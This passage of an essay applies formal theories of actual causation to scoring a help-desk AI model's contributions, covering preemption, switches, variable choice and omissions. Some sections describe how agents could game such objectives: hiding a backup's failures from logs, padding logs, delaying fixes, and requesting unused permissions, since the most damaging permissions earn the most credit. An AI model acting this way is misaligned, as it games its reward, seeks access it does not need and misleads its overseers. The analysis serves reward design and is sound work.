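In the switch, changing S changes both C1 and C2, so W must be empty. Setting S to 0 on its own leaves the user satisfied, so the dependence condition fails and the routing is not a cause.

In the preemption case, changing A would change both AF and BF, so only B can be in W. If the evaluator sets both A and B to 0, then AF = BF = 0 and the user is dissatisfied. Neither change alone would have had that result. The production condition holds because AF changes from 1 to 0 and itself passes the test. The asymmetry condition holds because, if the assistant had sent nothing, switching to A = 1 would have left the user satisfied whatever the backup did. The assistant's fix is therefore a cause. The backup's fix fails the production condition because its only path runs through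 BF, which is actually 0 and stays 0 if B is set to 0.

The asymmetry condition matters more when the model includes variables for whether each team is on duty. Let Z = 1 if the first team is on duty and Q = 1 if the second team is, suppose both are on duty, and let Y = (S ∧ Z) ∨ (¬S ∧ Q). Setting S and Q to 0 makes the user dissatisfied, so S = 1 passes the dependence condition. It also passes the production condition, because S affects Y directly. But S = 0 would have passed both conditions in the same way, with Z set to 0 instead of Q, so the routing fails the asymmetry condition and is still not a cause.

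The definition as written is flawed because it requires each intermediate variable to pass with the same W as the whole chain. In the paper's firing-squad example, a captain's order makes two riflemen shoot, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. The order is a but-for cause of the death. However, no variable is eligible for W, and with W empty neither shot passes, because the other rifleman still fires. The paper reaches the right verdict only by giving each shot its own W, as its algorithm also does.

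Lee and Bareinboim score the definitions on three cases. They treat the preempting event and each overdetermining event as causes, but not the switch.

| Definition | Switch | Preemption | Overdetermination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern–Pearl, all versions | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Beckers–Vennekens | Right | Wrong | Right |
| CNESS | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Nondeterministic extension | Wrong | Right | Right |
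| Productive actual causation | Right | Right | Right |

These marks are the authors' own, and some need qualifying. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition is right about overdetermination only in the sense that it counts the two events jointly as a cause. The Beckers–Vennekens row is dated 2018, but the authors test the simpler 2017 definition. The 2018 version also accounts for when events happen, which Beckers and Vennekens used to handle cases like the late backup.

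The comparison also leaves out definitions that need more information than the equations contain. Beckers and Vennekens (2014), in *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic*, describe one that Hall proposed in 2007, which requires a default value for each variable, such as 0 for sending nothing. An event is a cause if the outcome depends on it in either the actual situation or a reduced one, where the event and the outcome still occur and every variable has either its actual value or its default. If the backup had sent nothing, the user's satisfaction would have depended on the assistant's fix, so the fix is a cause. The switch case has no reduced situation in which the outcome depends on the switch, because everything in the model follows from S. Hall's definition therefore gives the preferred verdicts on both cases too, if the designer can specify the defaults.

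None of the formal definitions from NESS onwards solves the problem of double prevention and omission. Beckers proves that every but-for cause is a cause under NESS, the simpler Beckers–Vennekens definition and CNESS, and Lee and Bareinboim count examples of both double prevention and omission as causation. Hall's chains connect events, but the formal chains connect values of variables, so R = 0, a rollback that doesn't run, can be a link. Productive actual causation excludes the unused draft but counts the bodyguard's needless antidote as a cause. Lee and Bareinboim, like Halpern, leave that case to a separate ranking of what is normal.

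### When preemption and switching have the same equations

Under productive actual causation, the assistant earns its point in the preemption case only because the backup also sends a fix. Many real backups stand down when they see that someone else has started. If a willing backup sends a fix only when the assistant doesn't, the equations are AF = A, BF = ¬A and Y = AF ∨ BF. These are the switch equations with different letters, so the assistant's fix is not a cause, even though it solved the problem. Lee and Bareinboim accept this verdict for the model as it stands. Beckers treats a case of the same form as a clear example of causation. A trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor waits to shoot if the trainee doesn't, and under CNESS the trainee's shot is a cause.

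Lee and Bareinboim suggest two ways to recover the assistant's point. The first is to record who solved the problem, so that Y can be "assistant", "backup" or "nobody". The fix is then a but-for cause of Y = "assistant". But if the designer also records which team satisfied the user in the switch, the routing becomes a but-for cause of that more detailed outcome. The second is to treat the backup's withdrawal as a voluntary act and hold it fixed, following a legal doctrine about free intervening acts. It is hard to see why that doctrine would apply to a backup that is a program following a rule.

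The problem affects any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values. If the designer leaves AF and BF out of the original preemption model, its equation is Y = A ∨ (B ∧ ¬A), which becomes Y = A ∨ ¬A when B = 1. Leaving C1 and C2 out of the switch gives an equation of the same form, Y = S ∨ ¬S. Such a definition can't distinguish these models, so if it excludes the routing, it must also exclude the assistant's fix. Lee and Bareinboim conclude that a model must include intermediate steps or a more detailed outcome to distinguish preemption from switching.

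This reduction treats the backup's readiness as part of the context. If B remains a variable, the equation is the same as for overdetermination, and both agents are causes under productive actual causation. So a designer who leaves out the intermediate steps either denies the assistant its point or also gives one to the backup.

### Using intuitions to rule out definitions

Lee and Bareinboim treat a wrong verdict on either the switch or preemption as a defect. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, who proposed seven definitions of actual causation between 2020 and 2025, make the same argument in most of their papers, where they criticise rival definitions for failing to separate the switch from preemption with a backup that stands down. The argument is somewhat persuasive because people largely agree about both stories, and a definition that contradicts their judgements may not capture what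 they mean by "cause".

Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, thinks this is a poor way to disqualify definitions. He accepts that most philosophers deny that switches are causes, but points out that they disagree about which equations represent the stories. There is also no consensus on many of the other examples, as Andreas and Günther have acknowledged. He mainly objects that Andreas and Günther have changed their account of the two cases. They first distinguished the cases by the structure of the equations. In later papers, their verdicts on some versions also depend on whether the backup is deviant, for example because it violates a moral norm, as the supervising assassin's intention to kill does.

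Beckers tests the later view with a sequel to the assassin story in which the victim reaches hospital alive. A trainee surgeon removes the bullet while her supervisor stands ready to operate if she loses her nerve. The equations are the same as in the original story, and it seems just as clear that the trainee caused the patient to survive. But the supervisor is doing what he ought to do, so under the later definitions the trainee didn't save the patient. An assistant scored by these definitions could likewise get no credit for solving a help-desk problem if the company requires a backup to be on call. Beckers concludes that intuitions can't serve as fixed data when their own proponents have revised them.

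He prefers to start from general principles or from the purpose of causal claims. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), he rules out two definitions because they violate the principle that but-for dependence is always sufficient for causation. He bases his 2025 definition on how causal statements help people communicate and learn a model. These methods still rely partly on intuitions. He supports the dependence principle by citing a widespread consensus, but anyone who thinks that only producers are causes would reject it. His 2020 argument for CNESS was partly that the earlier definition gave a mistaken verdict on preemption. He also has a stake in the dispute, since CNESS and his 2025 definition are among those that Lee and Bareinboim say get the switch wrong.

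A designer can use the cases without settling this dispute, because she is deciding what to reward, not what causation is. She can refuse to reward routing between two equally good teams even if philosophers eventually decide that switches are causes. She can still reward useful routing. If only the first team can solve the problem, then Y = C1, so the user's satisfaction depends on the assistant's choice and the routing is a cause under every definition in the table.

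## Choosing the variables: how the causal model changes the verdict

Every definition so far applies to a model that somebody wrote. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, point out that once a modeller has chosen her variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and anyone can in principle check them by intervening. Nothing determines the choice of variables in the same way, so two people can write accurate models of the same support ticket, apply the same definition, and disagree about whether the assistant earned its point.

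### One ticket, two models

Suppose the assistant's fix solves the problem at 10:02 and the backup's fix arrives at 10:05. Let S again stand for the user's satisfaction. A model whose only equation is S = A ∨ B treats the two agents identically, so depending on the definition and the wording, the objective either rewards the backup for its late fix or rewards nobody. Adding the variables AF and BF restores the asymmetry between the agents.

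Halpern and Hitchcock conclude from the rock-throwing version that, to show that one event rather than another was the cause, a model needs a variable whose value would have been different if the other event had been the cause. In a murder trial with two gunmen, this variable might be the side on which the bullet entered the body.

A help desk might try to record which fix worked in a single "solved by" field in its log. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a similar variable, whose two values are Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and Billy's rock hitting it. This variable fails because the bottle shatters under either value, so the shattering can't depend on anyone's throw. Adding "nobody" as a third value still doesn't distinguish the assistant's fix from the backup's. If the evaluator removes the assistant's fix by setting A to 0, the field changes to "backup" and the user is still satisfied. If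 she also freezes the field, it still reads "assistant" and the user is again satisfied. Only removing both fixes makes the user dissatisfied, so under the modified definition each is only part of a cause. The designer needs a separate yes-or-no field for each fix, so that the evaluator can hold the backup's field at "no" while she changes what the assistant did.

### The forest fire with its mechanism added

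Extra variables can also change the verdict when both causes really did operate. In the dry forest, FF = L ∨ MD, and under the modified definition the lightning and the match are each part of a cause. Halpern adds three variables for how the fire came about, here renamed:

- OL = L ∧ ¬MD (lightning only)
- OM = ¬L ∧ MD (match only)
- LM = L ∧ MD (both)
- FF = OL ∨ OM ∨ LM

The lightning strikes and the match is dropped (L = MD = 1), so OL = OM = 0 and LM = 1. If the evaluator freezes OL and OM at 0 and sets L to 0, then LM = 0 and there is no fire. The lightning is now a cause in its own right, and by the same argument so is the match.

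Halpern then keeps only OM, so that FF = L ∨ OM. Setting L to 0 while freezing OM at 0 again prevents the fire, so the lightning is a cause. But if the evaluator sets MD to 0, the forest burns whatever she freezes, because L is still 1, and the match is no longer even part of a cause.

| Model of the fire | Lightning | Match |
|---|---|---|
| L, MD and FF only | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
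| OL, OM and LM added | Cause | Cause |
| OM alone added | Cause | Neither |

The forest burns under the same combinations of lightning and match in all three models. Halpern considers their different verdicts a strength of the definition. A modeller who includes the mechanism presumably cares about it, and one who includes only OM cares only whether lightning was responsible. This defence is reasonable when someone is explaining a fire, but less reassuring when the verdict determines a reward. A designer who adds a field for "only the backup's fix took effect", perhaps for a monthly report, stops rewarding the backup whenever both fixes take effect together.

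### The train on reconverging tracks

In the railway example that the term "switch" comes from, an engineer flips a switch (F = 1), which sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin and the train arrives on time. If the model contains only the switch, the track taken and the arrival, the flip is not a cause of the arrival under any of the three definitions, because the train arrives either way.

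Now suppose the modeller uses LT and RT for whether the train is on the left and right tracks. The equations are then the same as in the example of the ticket routed between two good teams, so the flip is a cause by the same argument, with LT frozen at 0.

She could instead use LB and RB for whether the left and right tracks are blocked. The train then arrives if (F ∧ ¬RB) ∨ (¬F ∧ ¬LB), and in fact both tracks are clear. Under the original and updated definitions, she can imagine that the left track is blocked, so the flip is a cause. Under the modified definition, she can only hold LB at its actual value of 0, and the train arrives whatever she does with the switch. Halpern concludes that the flip isn't a cause. It is still part of a cause, because flipping the switch back and blocking the left track would together stop the train, and neither change would alone.

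| Variables | Original and updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Track taken | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Track blocked | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Train on this track | Cause | Cause |

Halpern and Hitchcock prefer the "blocked" variables because a train can't be on both tracks at once, so LT and RT are not independent. Halpern also replies to the LT and RT model by discounting the imagined situation as abnormal, since a train normally takes the left track when the switch points left. But the modified definition's verdict on preemption also relies on an abnormal situation, the one with BF frozen at 0. A designer who discounts the first situation has to explain why she accepts the second.

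For the help desk, the better fields would record whether each team was available, not which team had the ticket. With those fields, an objective that uses the modified definition doesn't reward routing between two good teams, as long as it rewards causes but not parts of causes.

### Satisfied at 10:02

A designer might try to avoid the problem of preemption by making the outcome more specific, such as "satisfied at 10:02". Without the assistant, the backup would have satisfied the user at 10:05, which is a different outcome. The assistant's fix is therefore a but-for cause of "satisfied at 10:02", even in a model without AF and BF.

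However, specifying the time in the variable also makes delays count as causes. Suppose the assistant could solve a ticket at 10:02 but holds it until 11:02. The delay is a but-for cause of "satisfied at 11:02", though not of "satisfied today". If the objective rewards the assistant for causing satisfaction at whatever time it occurred, the assistant is rewarded for the delay.

Philosophers have long asked whether a fire that heavy rain delays is the same fire that would have occurred without the rain. Halpern and Hitchcock doubt that metaphysical speculation can settle this, and ask instead which variables would mislead the modeller. In their example, a careless camper goes camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, he starts a fire. If C represents the camping trip and a single variable F represents a fire at any time, the equations C = ¬F and F = C have no solution.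 With separate variables F₁ for a fire in May and F₂ for a fire in June, the equations are C = ¬F₁ and F₂ = C ∧ ¬F₁. If there is no fire in May, its absence is a but-for cause of the fire in June, but not of a fire in one month or the other.

Describing how an outcome happened has a similar effect. Halpern notes that his three fire variables could represent intensity, with the fire burning more fiercely when lightning and match combine. Each is then a but-for cause of the fiercer fire. If two simultaneous fixes leave the user with two messages, each agent is a but-for cause of "satisfied, with two messages". The more detail the outcome includes, the more agents can claim to have caused it, including some whose contribution the user didn't value.

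### What makes a model apt

Halpern and Pearl accept that the choice of model is ultimately subjective and depends partly on the model's purpose. Halpern and Hitchcock think that modellers can still defend or criticise particular choices, as opposing lawyers do. One of their requirements is that different variables not be logically related. "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" can't be separate variables, because no intervention could make the second true and the first false.

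A variable also needs enough values. In another of their examples, a major and a sergeant both order soldiers to march, and the soldiers obey the major if the orders conflict. If the only possible order in the model is to march, the model can't represent the major's priority, so the variables for the orders need a value for "some other order".

Adding possible values to a variable can change the verdict, even under the modified definition. In Sjur Dyrkolbotn's example in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, she is a but-for cause of Bob's death and Jane is not even part of a cause. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, Bob survives only if both women give less, so Jane is part of a cause even though she did the same thing in both versions.

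Dyrkolbotn thinks Jane should count as a cause in both, and proposes a principle of presumption, which he summarises as "preemption requires proof". An event is a putative cause if, roughly, the outcome would have depended on it had some of the actual causes been different. Under the principle, a putative cause counts as a cause unless the model contains evidence that something blocked it. This evidence must be a variable that isn't itself a cause, and whose value changes in every imagined situation where the outcome depends on the event.

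In the detailed help-desk model, the evaluator can make satisfaction depend on the backup by setting A to 0. BF then changes from 0 to 1. Because BF isn't a cause, its actual value of 0 is evidence that something blocked the backup. In the model S = A ∨ B, only A changes, and A is a cause, so the backup must count as a cause too. Nothing in the model of Bob's poisoning shows that Julie's dose blocked Jane's, so the modified definition violates the principle. Dyrkolbotn gives a more complicated example in which the updated definition also violates it.

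The principle gives a designer a good reason to record BF. But using it to assign rewards favours agents with incomplete records, because a backup counts as a cause by default if nobody logs its failures.

Another requirement is stability. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that a modeller has good reason to accept a model if adding variables would not change its verdict. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) shows that the verdict may never settle. Using the updated definition, he constructs cases in which it alternates forever as variables are added, even though each addition preserves every relation between the existing variables. The alternation depends on new variables taking abnormal values. Under suitable assumptions about what is normal, an added variable can change a cause into a non-cause, but no later addition can change it back. A verdict that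 an agent deserves its point is therefore less secure than a verdict that it doesn't, since another variable might overturn it.

Halpern allows variables that structure the story without corresponding to any physical part of the system, and OL and OM might be such variables. But a modeller who adds a variable must be able to intervene on it. BF meets this requirement because a fix can fail to install even when nobody else has solved the problem.

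### Causation without structural equations

A designer might hope to avoid choosing variables by using a definition that doesn't need structural equations. Halpern and Rafael Pass offer one in *Causality Without Causal Models*. On their definition, A is a cause of B if three conditions hold:

- A and B are both true.
- There is a true statement C, from a permitted set, such that if A had been false and C true, B would have been false.
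- No weaker statement than A would also meet the second condition.

This works with any account of what would have happened, including Lewis's closest possible worlds. It also applies to causes that the older definitions can't express, such as an agent's beliefs. In a structural model, it agrees with the modified definition if C must be a list of variables' actual values. For the assistant's fix, C is "BF = 0".

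The designer still has to choose the permitted set, and this choice matters as much as the choice of variables. Suppose she also permits statements containing "or". "AF = 0 or BF = 0" is true, because BF is 0. The evaluator may make it true in the imagined situation by setting both AF and BF to 0. Setting B to 0 as well leaves the user dissatisfied, so the late backup now counts as a cause. Halpern and Pass give the same example with Billy's rock in place of the backup.

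They get the same result from backtracking, which means letting an imagined change alter earlier events. If the closest situation without the backup's fix is one where the ticket never reached either agent, then neither sends a fix, the user stays dissatisfied, and the backup's fix again counts as a cause.

### Agents that influence the model

*Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) argues that a causal model needs a clear rationale and ideally peer review, and asks who may create one. That question matters more when the rewarded agents also write the logs. If a backup can stop the desk from recording BF, the model reduces to S = A ∨ B, and the backup may then earn a point for every late fix. Neither agent has to falsify an entry or change what it does for the user.

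An agent could also gain credit as a cause from an extra log entry. Caltais and colleagues construct a fault tree in which a component's failure counts as a cause under the original and updated definitions, although it can never affect whether the system fails. Suppose, similarly, that a third agent adds a friendly note (N = 1) to the assistant's fix. The equation S = A ∨ (A ∧ N) simplifies to S = A, so the note doesn't affect satisfaction. But if the log also records the installation of the fix as P = A, someone could write the model as S = P ∨ (A ∧ N). Setting P to 0 makes satisfaction depend on the note, so the note is a cause under both definitions.

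The modified definition gives some protection. Caltais and colleagues prove that in models built only from "and" and "or", its verdicts on basic events (those with no causes inside the model) depend only on how the outcome varies with those events. The note by itself is therefore not a cause. But P is not a basic event, and the conjunction of P = 1 and N = 1 is a cause, so an objective that rewards parts of causes still rewards the note.

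### A procedure for choosing variables

1. **Describe the outcome only as finely as its value varies.** If a fix at 10:05 is as good as one at 10:02, use one value for both, and if speed matters, set a deadline. The description is too fine if an agent earns a point for a delay or for a detail the user didn't care about.
2. **Record separately whether each agent's fix worked.** Something is missing if swapping the agents' names leaves the model unchanged when everyone agrees about who solved the problem.
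3. **Check that each variable could change while the others stay fixed.** A variable is suspect if nobody can describe what would have to happen for it to depart from its equation.
4. **List the options each agent really had.** The list needs another look if one agent's verdict changes when the designer adds an option that a different agent never used.
5. **Add the next plausible detail and apply the definition again.** If the verdict changes, the designer has to decide whether she would want to reward that detail, and give her reason.
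6. **Fix the variables in advance, and take their values from systems the agents can't edit.** A warning sign is that an agent earns more points after a change in logging, while users are no more satisfied than before.

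## Outcomes the agent merely allowed

In the omission case, the assistant's silence is a but-for cause of the user's satisfaction, so the assistant earns a point under the Halpern–Pearl definitions and their NESS-based rivals. Undeserved points like this one could add up, because an assistant on a busy desk stays silent far more often than it acts.

### Ninety successes or twenty

Suppose the assistant is present in 100 sessions. In 20 of them, it solves a problem that nobody else would have solved. In 70 sessions the user solves the problem alone while the assistant stays silent, and in the other 10 the user fails. The number of successes the assistant caused depends on which alternatives the evaluator considers.

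| Sessions | Only alternative is doing nothing | Alternatives include interrupting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 that the assistant solves | 20 | 20 |
| 70 that users solve alone | 0 | 70 |
| 10 that fail | 0 | 0 |
| Successes caused | 20 | 90 |

The assistant did nothing in the 70 sessions. If the evaluator may compare what happened only with the assistant doing nothing, the two cases are identical and she gives no point for the silence. If she may also compare it with an interruption, which would have made all 70 users fail, she gives a point for every silence.

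There are 90 satisfied users, so an outcome objective would also give 90 points. When the alternatives include interruption, the causal objective gives the same score, so the word "cause" no longer excludes other people's work. An assistant that never did anything would still get 70 points.

The but-for test requires only that the outcome fail under some alternative, so giving an agent another option can increase the number of successes it has caused but never reduce it. Suppose that 30 of the 70 users work in a program the assistant can't reach. It can spoil only the other 40 attempts, so it earns 60 points. If the company then gives it access to the program, it earns 90, although it behaves as before and no more users are satisfied. An assistant that can request permissions therefore has a reason to request ones it will never use. With the power to lock any account in the company, for example,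 it could get some credit for every user who finished her work that day. The permissions that add the most points are those that would let it do the most damage.

The designer could remove interruption from the list, which amounts to choosing a baseline, the behaviour with which she compares what the assistant did. But if a user asks for help and the assistant doesn't respond, the designer may well want to say that its silence caused the failure. She therefore needs a principle that distinguishes ignoring a request from not interrupting.

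### Four views of omissions

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2018) describes a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot weather. Her neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and they die. Everyone agrees that the flowers would have survived if the weather had been cool or the neighbour had watered them, but philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour's omission caused their death. The paper distinguishes four views on this question.

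Beebee (2004) and Michael Moore hold that omissions are never causes. They argue that causation relates events, and an omission is the absence of an event. *The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences* resists this argument by defining each type of absence through its causal powers. Lewis thought it obviously absurd to say that absences are never causes, since that means denying that a void is deadly. Doctors also routinely cite absences as causes, for example when a baby lacks oxygen because part of the wall between the two sides of its heart is missing.

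Beebee accepts that her view contradicts much of what people say, but argues that the opposing view does too. Most people would call Jones's failure to close some fire doors a cause of the resulting fire. Brown, who lives across the city and has never heard of Jones, also failed to close them, but most people would deny that this was a cause. The view that omissions are never causes contradicts the judgment about Jones, and the view that every omission on which the fire depends is a cause contradicts the judgment about Brown. Beebee can still say that a plant died because somebody failed to water it. On her account, "because" introduces an explanation, which can give information about an event's causal history without naming one of its causes. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated (2024)* replies that this account of ordinary talk isn't enough, and rejects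 several arguments for the view that omissions are never causes, including appeals to a simpler ontology.

Under Beebee's view, the assistant caused 20 successes. However, it isn't always obvious what the designer should count as an omission. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath has done something or merely not breathed. Similarly, if the help desk software shows a pop-up after five minutes unless the assistant postpones it, the assistant has to act to leave the user in peace, whereas without pop-ups it only has to do nothing. Its score therefore depends on the software's default settings. Also, if omissions never count, an agent can obey the rule "do not cause harm" while letting a harm happen that it could easily have prevented.

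Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer disagree and count omissions as genuine causes in cases like the flowers. The usual objection is that this makes everyone who failed to act a cause, even the Queen. Beebee points out that her own failure to shoot Maite before Maite put the kettle on would be one cause of Maite's drinking her coffee in Mexico City. The assistant's failure to interrupt, for which it got 70 points, would be the same kind of cause.

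Beebee considers letting her opponents count an omission as a cause only if the omitted act occurs in some possible situation reasonably close to the actual one. She has no inclination to shoot anybody, so the situation in which she shoots Maite is very distant, and her not shooting Maite would not count. She rejects this repair, mainly because she sees no sensible way to say how close is close enough. A designer could set an arbitrary threshold, such as a one per cent chance that the assistant would have interrupted, but this would create a bad incentive, because an assistant that was always on the verge of interrupting would earn a point whenever it held back, while a reliably quiet one would earn nothing.

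Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give omissions a secondary causal status. In Hall's terms, the flowers' death depends on the neighbour's omission, but the omission doesn't produce it. A designer might reflect this by awarding a fraction w of a point for each omission, so that the assistant scores 20 + 70w. If w is 1/2, it scores 55, mostly for restraint. Restraint contributes less than half the score only if w is below 2/7, and even then the assistant can raise its score by acquiring new ways to spoil outcomes.

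Sarah McGrath holds that an omission is a cause only if something was supposed to happen instead. On her definition, an omission causes an outcome if both occur and the omitted act is a normal would-be preventer of that outcome. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, explain this with the example of Mary, who promises to water her friend Sam's plant and doesn't. Her watering the plant is a normal would-be preventer of its death because she was supposed to water it. George Bush could also have saved the plant by watering it, but nobody expected him to, so his omission is not a cause.

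This distinguishes the two cases of silence in the designer's example. An interruption would have prevented the user's satisfaction, but the assistant wasn't supposed to interrupt, so its silence doesn't count as a cause of that satisfaction, and the assistant has caused 20 successes. If a user asks for help and the assistant ignores her, its silence is a cause of her dissatisfaction, because it should have prevented that dissatisfaction by fixing her problem.

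Beebee objects that whether one thing caused another shouldn't depend on human rules. If it did, two people with different standards for what a drug company can reasonably foresee would disagree about whether its failure to warn patients caused their side effects, and neither would be wrong. It also isn't always clear what is normal. In one of her examples, Flora tends to do favours for her neighbours and always stops after about a month. She waters someone's orchids for thirty days, then stops, and the orchids die. Her stopping is abnormal compared with the past month but normal compared with her past favours. *Absence and Abnormality* argues that mechanisms of double prevention are counterexamples to norm-based accounts.

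The objection about human rules has less force against a designer, who assigns rewards and can make rules for the purpose. She might even leave out causation and penalise the assistant directly for neglecting a ticket. Lawyers face a similar choice. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, discusses Andrew Simester's view that omissions can cause outcomes, and asks for a fuller explanation of why the law should adopt it instead of treating omissions as a separate ground of responsibility.

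### How people judge omissions

If McGrath is right, people will call an omission a cause when it violates a norm and not otherwise. Henne and colleagues tested this with a fictional game, Bash Ball, in which Runners try to cross into the other team's zone and Bashers try to hit them with balls. Zach, a Basher, doesn't tell his teammate Harmon where the opposing Basher is, and Harmon is put out of the game. Half of the 58 participants read that Bashers may talk to their Runners, and the other half read that the rules forbid it. Asked whether Zach's silence caused Harmon to get out, 21 of 29 (72%) agreed when Zach was allowed to speak, compared with 7 of 29 (24%) when he wasn't.

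In a second experiment, with 65 participants, Janet is supposed to oil a machine, but neither she nor Kate does, and it breaks down. Some participants read that Kate was Janet's backup, and others read that nobody expected Kate to oil it.

| Kate's role | Janet's omission was a cause | Kate's omission was a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Backup (37 participants) | 95% | 92% |
| No duty (28 participants) | 96% | 21% |

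People are therefore willing to name two omissions as causes of the same breakdown, and Kate's role changes their verdict on her but not on Janet. Henne and colleagues describe an earlier study by Clarke and colleagues about two drivers who collide because neither brakes. Participants were more willing to say that the driver with the red light caused the collision by not braking than to say the same of the driver with the green light.

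The samples are small, and the participants in Henne and colleagues' two experiments were Americans paid less than 50 cents for an online survey. More importantly for a causal objective, the outcome in each story is bad. The nearest match to the quiet assistant is Zach when the rules forbid him to speak, since he too refrains from something he shouldn't do. Most people denied that his omission was a cause, but nobody asked them about credit for a success.

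Norms also affect judgements about actions, which would complicate a reward. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, which Halpern and Hitchcock describe, only administrative staff may take pens from a receptionist's desk. A professor and an administrative assistant each take one, and the receptionist later has none left to write down a message. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same claim about the assistant.

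Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller gap, with the professor rated 4.05 and the assistant 2.51. When they changed the story so that professors could take pens too, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant had done nothing different. A reward based on these judgements would change one agent's score whenever somebody changed the rules for another.

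### The antidote in the unpoisoned coffee

A designer might hope to find a definition that gives the right verdict on omissions by using the equations more cleverly. The case of the bodyguard who puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned shows why this can't always work. Let N = 1 mean that the assassin puts in no poison, B = 1 that the bodyguard adds the antidote, and V = 1 that the victim survives. The victim survives if either holds, so the model matches that of the dry forest:

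| | Forest fire | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | FF = L ∨ MD | V = N ∨ B |
| Actual values | L = MD = 1 | N = B = 1 |
| Candidate cause | The match (MD = 1) | The antidote (B = 1) |

The models are isomorphic, meaning that renaming the variables turns one into the other. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore treat the match and the antidote alike. Under such a definition, if the match caused the fire, then the antidote saved the victim, but most people accept only the first claim. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism. It also affects the hot weather and the neighbour, because the flowers' death depends on both in the same way.

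Sometimes a modeller can escape by adding a variable. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest one for whether the antidote neutralised any poison. Let P = 1 mean that there is poison in the coffee:

- PN = P ∧ B
- V = ¬P ∨ PN

There was no poison, so PN = 0. The antidote could affect survival only by making PN equal to 1. It didn't, so it doesn't count as a cause, for the same reason as the backup's late fix. The help desk can add a similar variable that records whether a cancellation stopped a scheduled rollback. But this kind of variable doesn't stop an agent from getting credit for restraint. If the evaluator freezes PN at 0 and sets P to 1, the victim dies. Under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions, the assassin therefore gets full credit for the victim's survival just by not poisoning him.

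### Ranking situations by how normal they are

Halpern and Hitchcock mainly solve this by adding information that the equations lack. Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) gives the example of a man who usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00. One day the traffic is unusually bad and he gets home at 6:10. He would have been on time if he had left at 5:20, but people blame the traffic, because they tend to imagine changing what was unusual and leaving the rest alone.

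To make this precise, call any assignment of values to all the endogenous variables a world, even if the values don't fit the equations. A normality ordering compares worlds:

- s ⪰ s′ means that s is at least as normal as s′.
- s ≻ s′ means that s is strictly more normal.
- s ≡ s′ means that they are equally normal.

Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″. Two worlds may be incomparable, meaning neither is at least as normal as the other. As a rough guide, s is more normal than s′ if some variables have more typical values in s and none has a less typical value. If each world is more typical than the other in some respect, they are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them.

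The ordering doesn't change what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, which the equations still determine. It only restricts the comparisons that can reveal a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock take the updated Halpern–Pearl definition and add one requirement to AC2(a):

- s[X ← x′, W ← w] ⪰ s[actual]

The world on the left, the witness world, results from setting X to x′ and W to w. The evaluator can't use a witness world that is less normal than the actual world or incomparable with it. The ordering also makes causation a matter of degree, since one cause is better than another if its most normal witness world is more normal than the other's.

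For the flowers, let H = 1 mean hot weather, G = 1 that the neighbour waters the garden, and D = 1 that the flowers die, so that D = H ∧ ¬G. Three worlds matter:

- **Actual:** H = 1, G = 0, D = 1
- **Cool:** H = 0, G = 0, D = 0, the witness world for the hot weather
- **Watered:** H = 1, G = 1, D = 0, the witness world for the neighbour's omission

Each of the four views then corresponds to a way of ordering them.

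| View | Ordering | Neighbour's omission |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | Cool ≻ Actual ≻ Watered | Not a cause |
| Omissions have secondary status | Cool ≻ Watered ⪰ Actual | A cause, but a worse one than the weather |
| All such omissions are causes | Cool ≡ Watered ⪰ Actual | As good a cause as the weather |
| It depends on what the neighbour should have done | Watered ⪰ Actual only if she was supposed to water | A cause only if she was supposed to water |

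People with different views can thus agree on the equations and disagree only about what is normal. This describes the dispute but doesn't settle it, so a designer still has to choose a row.

Suppose that adding poison and adding an antidote are both atypical in this ordering. The actual world has an antidote and no poison, while the witness world has poison and no antidote. Each world is more typical than the other in one respect, so they are incomparable and the antidote is not a cause. The assassin's restraint has the same witness world, so it isn't a cause either. In the forest example, the witness world has neither lightning nor a match. It is more normal than the actual world, so the lightning and the match both remain causes.

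The possibility of incomparable worlds is essential here. In their earlier paper on modelling, Halpern and Hitchcock instead gave each world a number, with 0 for the most normal. Coffee with neither additive had rank 0, coffee with one had rank 1, and coffee with both had rank 2. They concluded that the antidote was not a cause, but under this ranking it should have counted as one. The actual world and the witness world each contain one additive, so both have rank 1, and the paper's rule allows a witness world of equal rank.

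### When doing the job is normal

Norms about what an agent is supposed to do help with omissions, but they can have an awkward effect on actions. Suppose the assistant is supposed to fix problems and does so. The witness world, in which it sends nothing, is then less normal than the actual world, so its fix is not a cause. The 100 sessions now have a third possible score:

| What is typical for the assistant | 20 fixes | 70 silences | Total |
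|---|---|---|---|
| No ordering | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Doing nothing | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Sending fixes and not interrupting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

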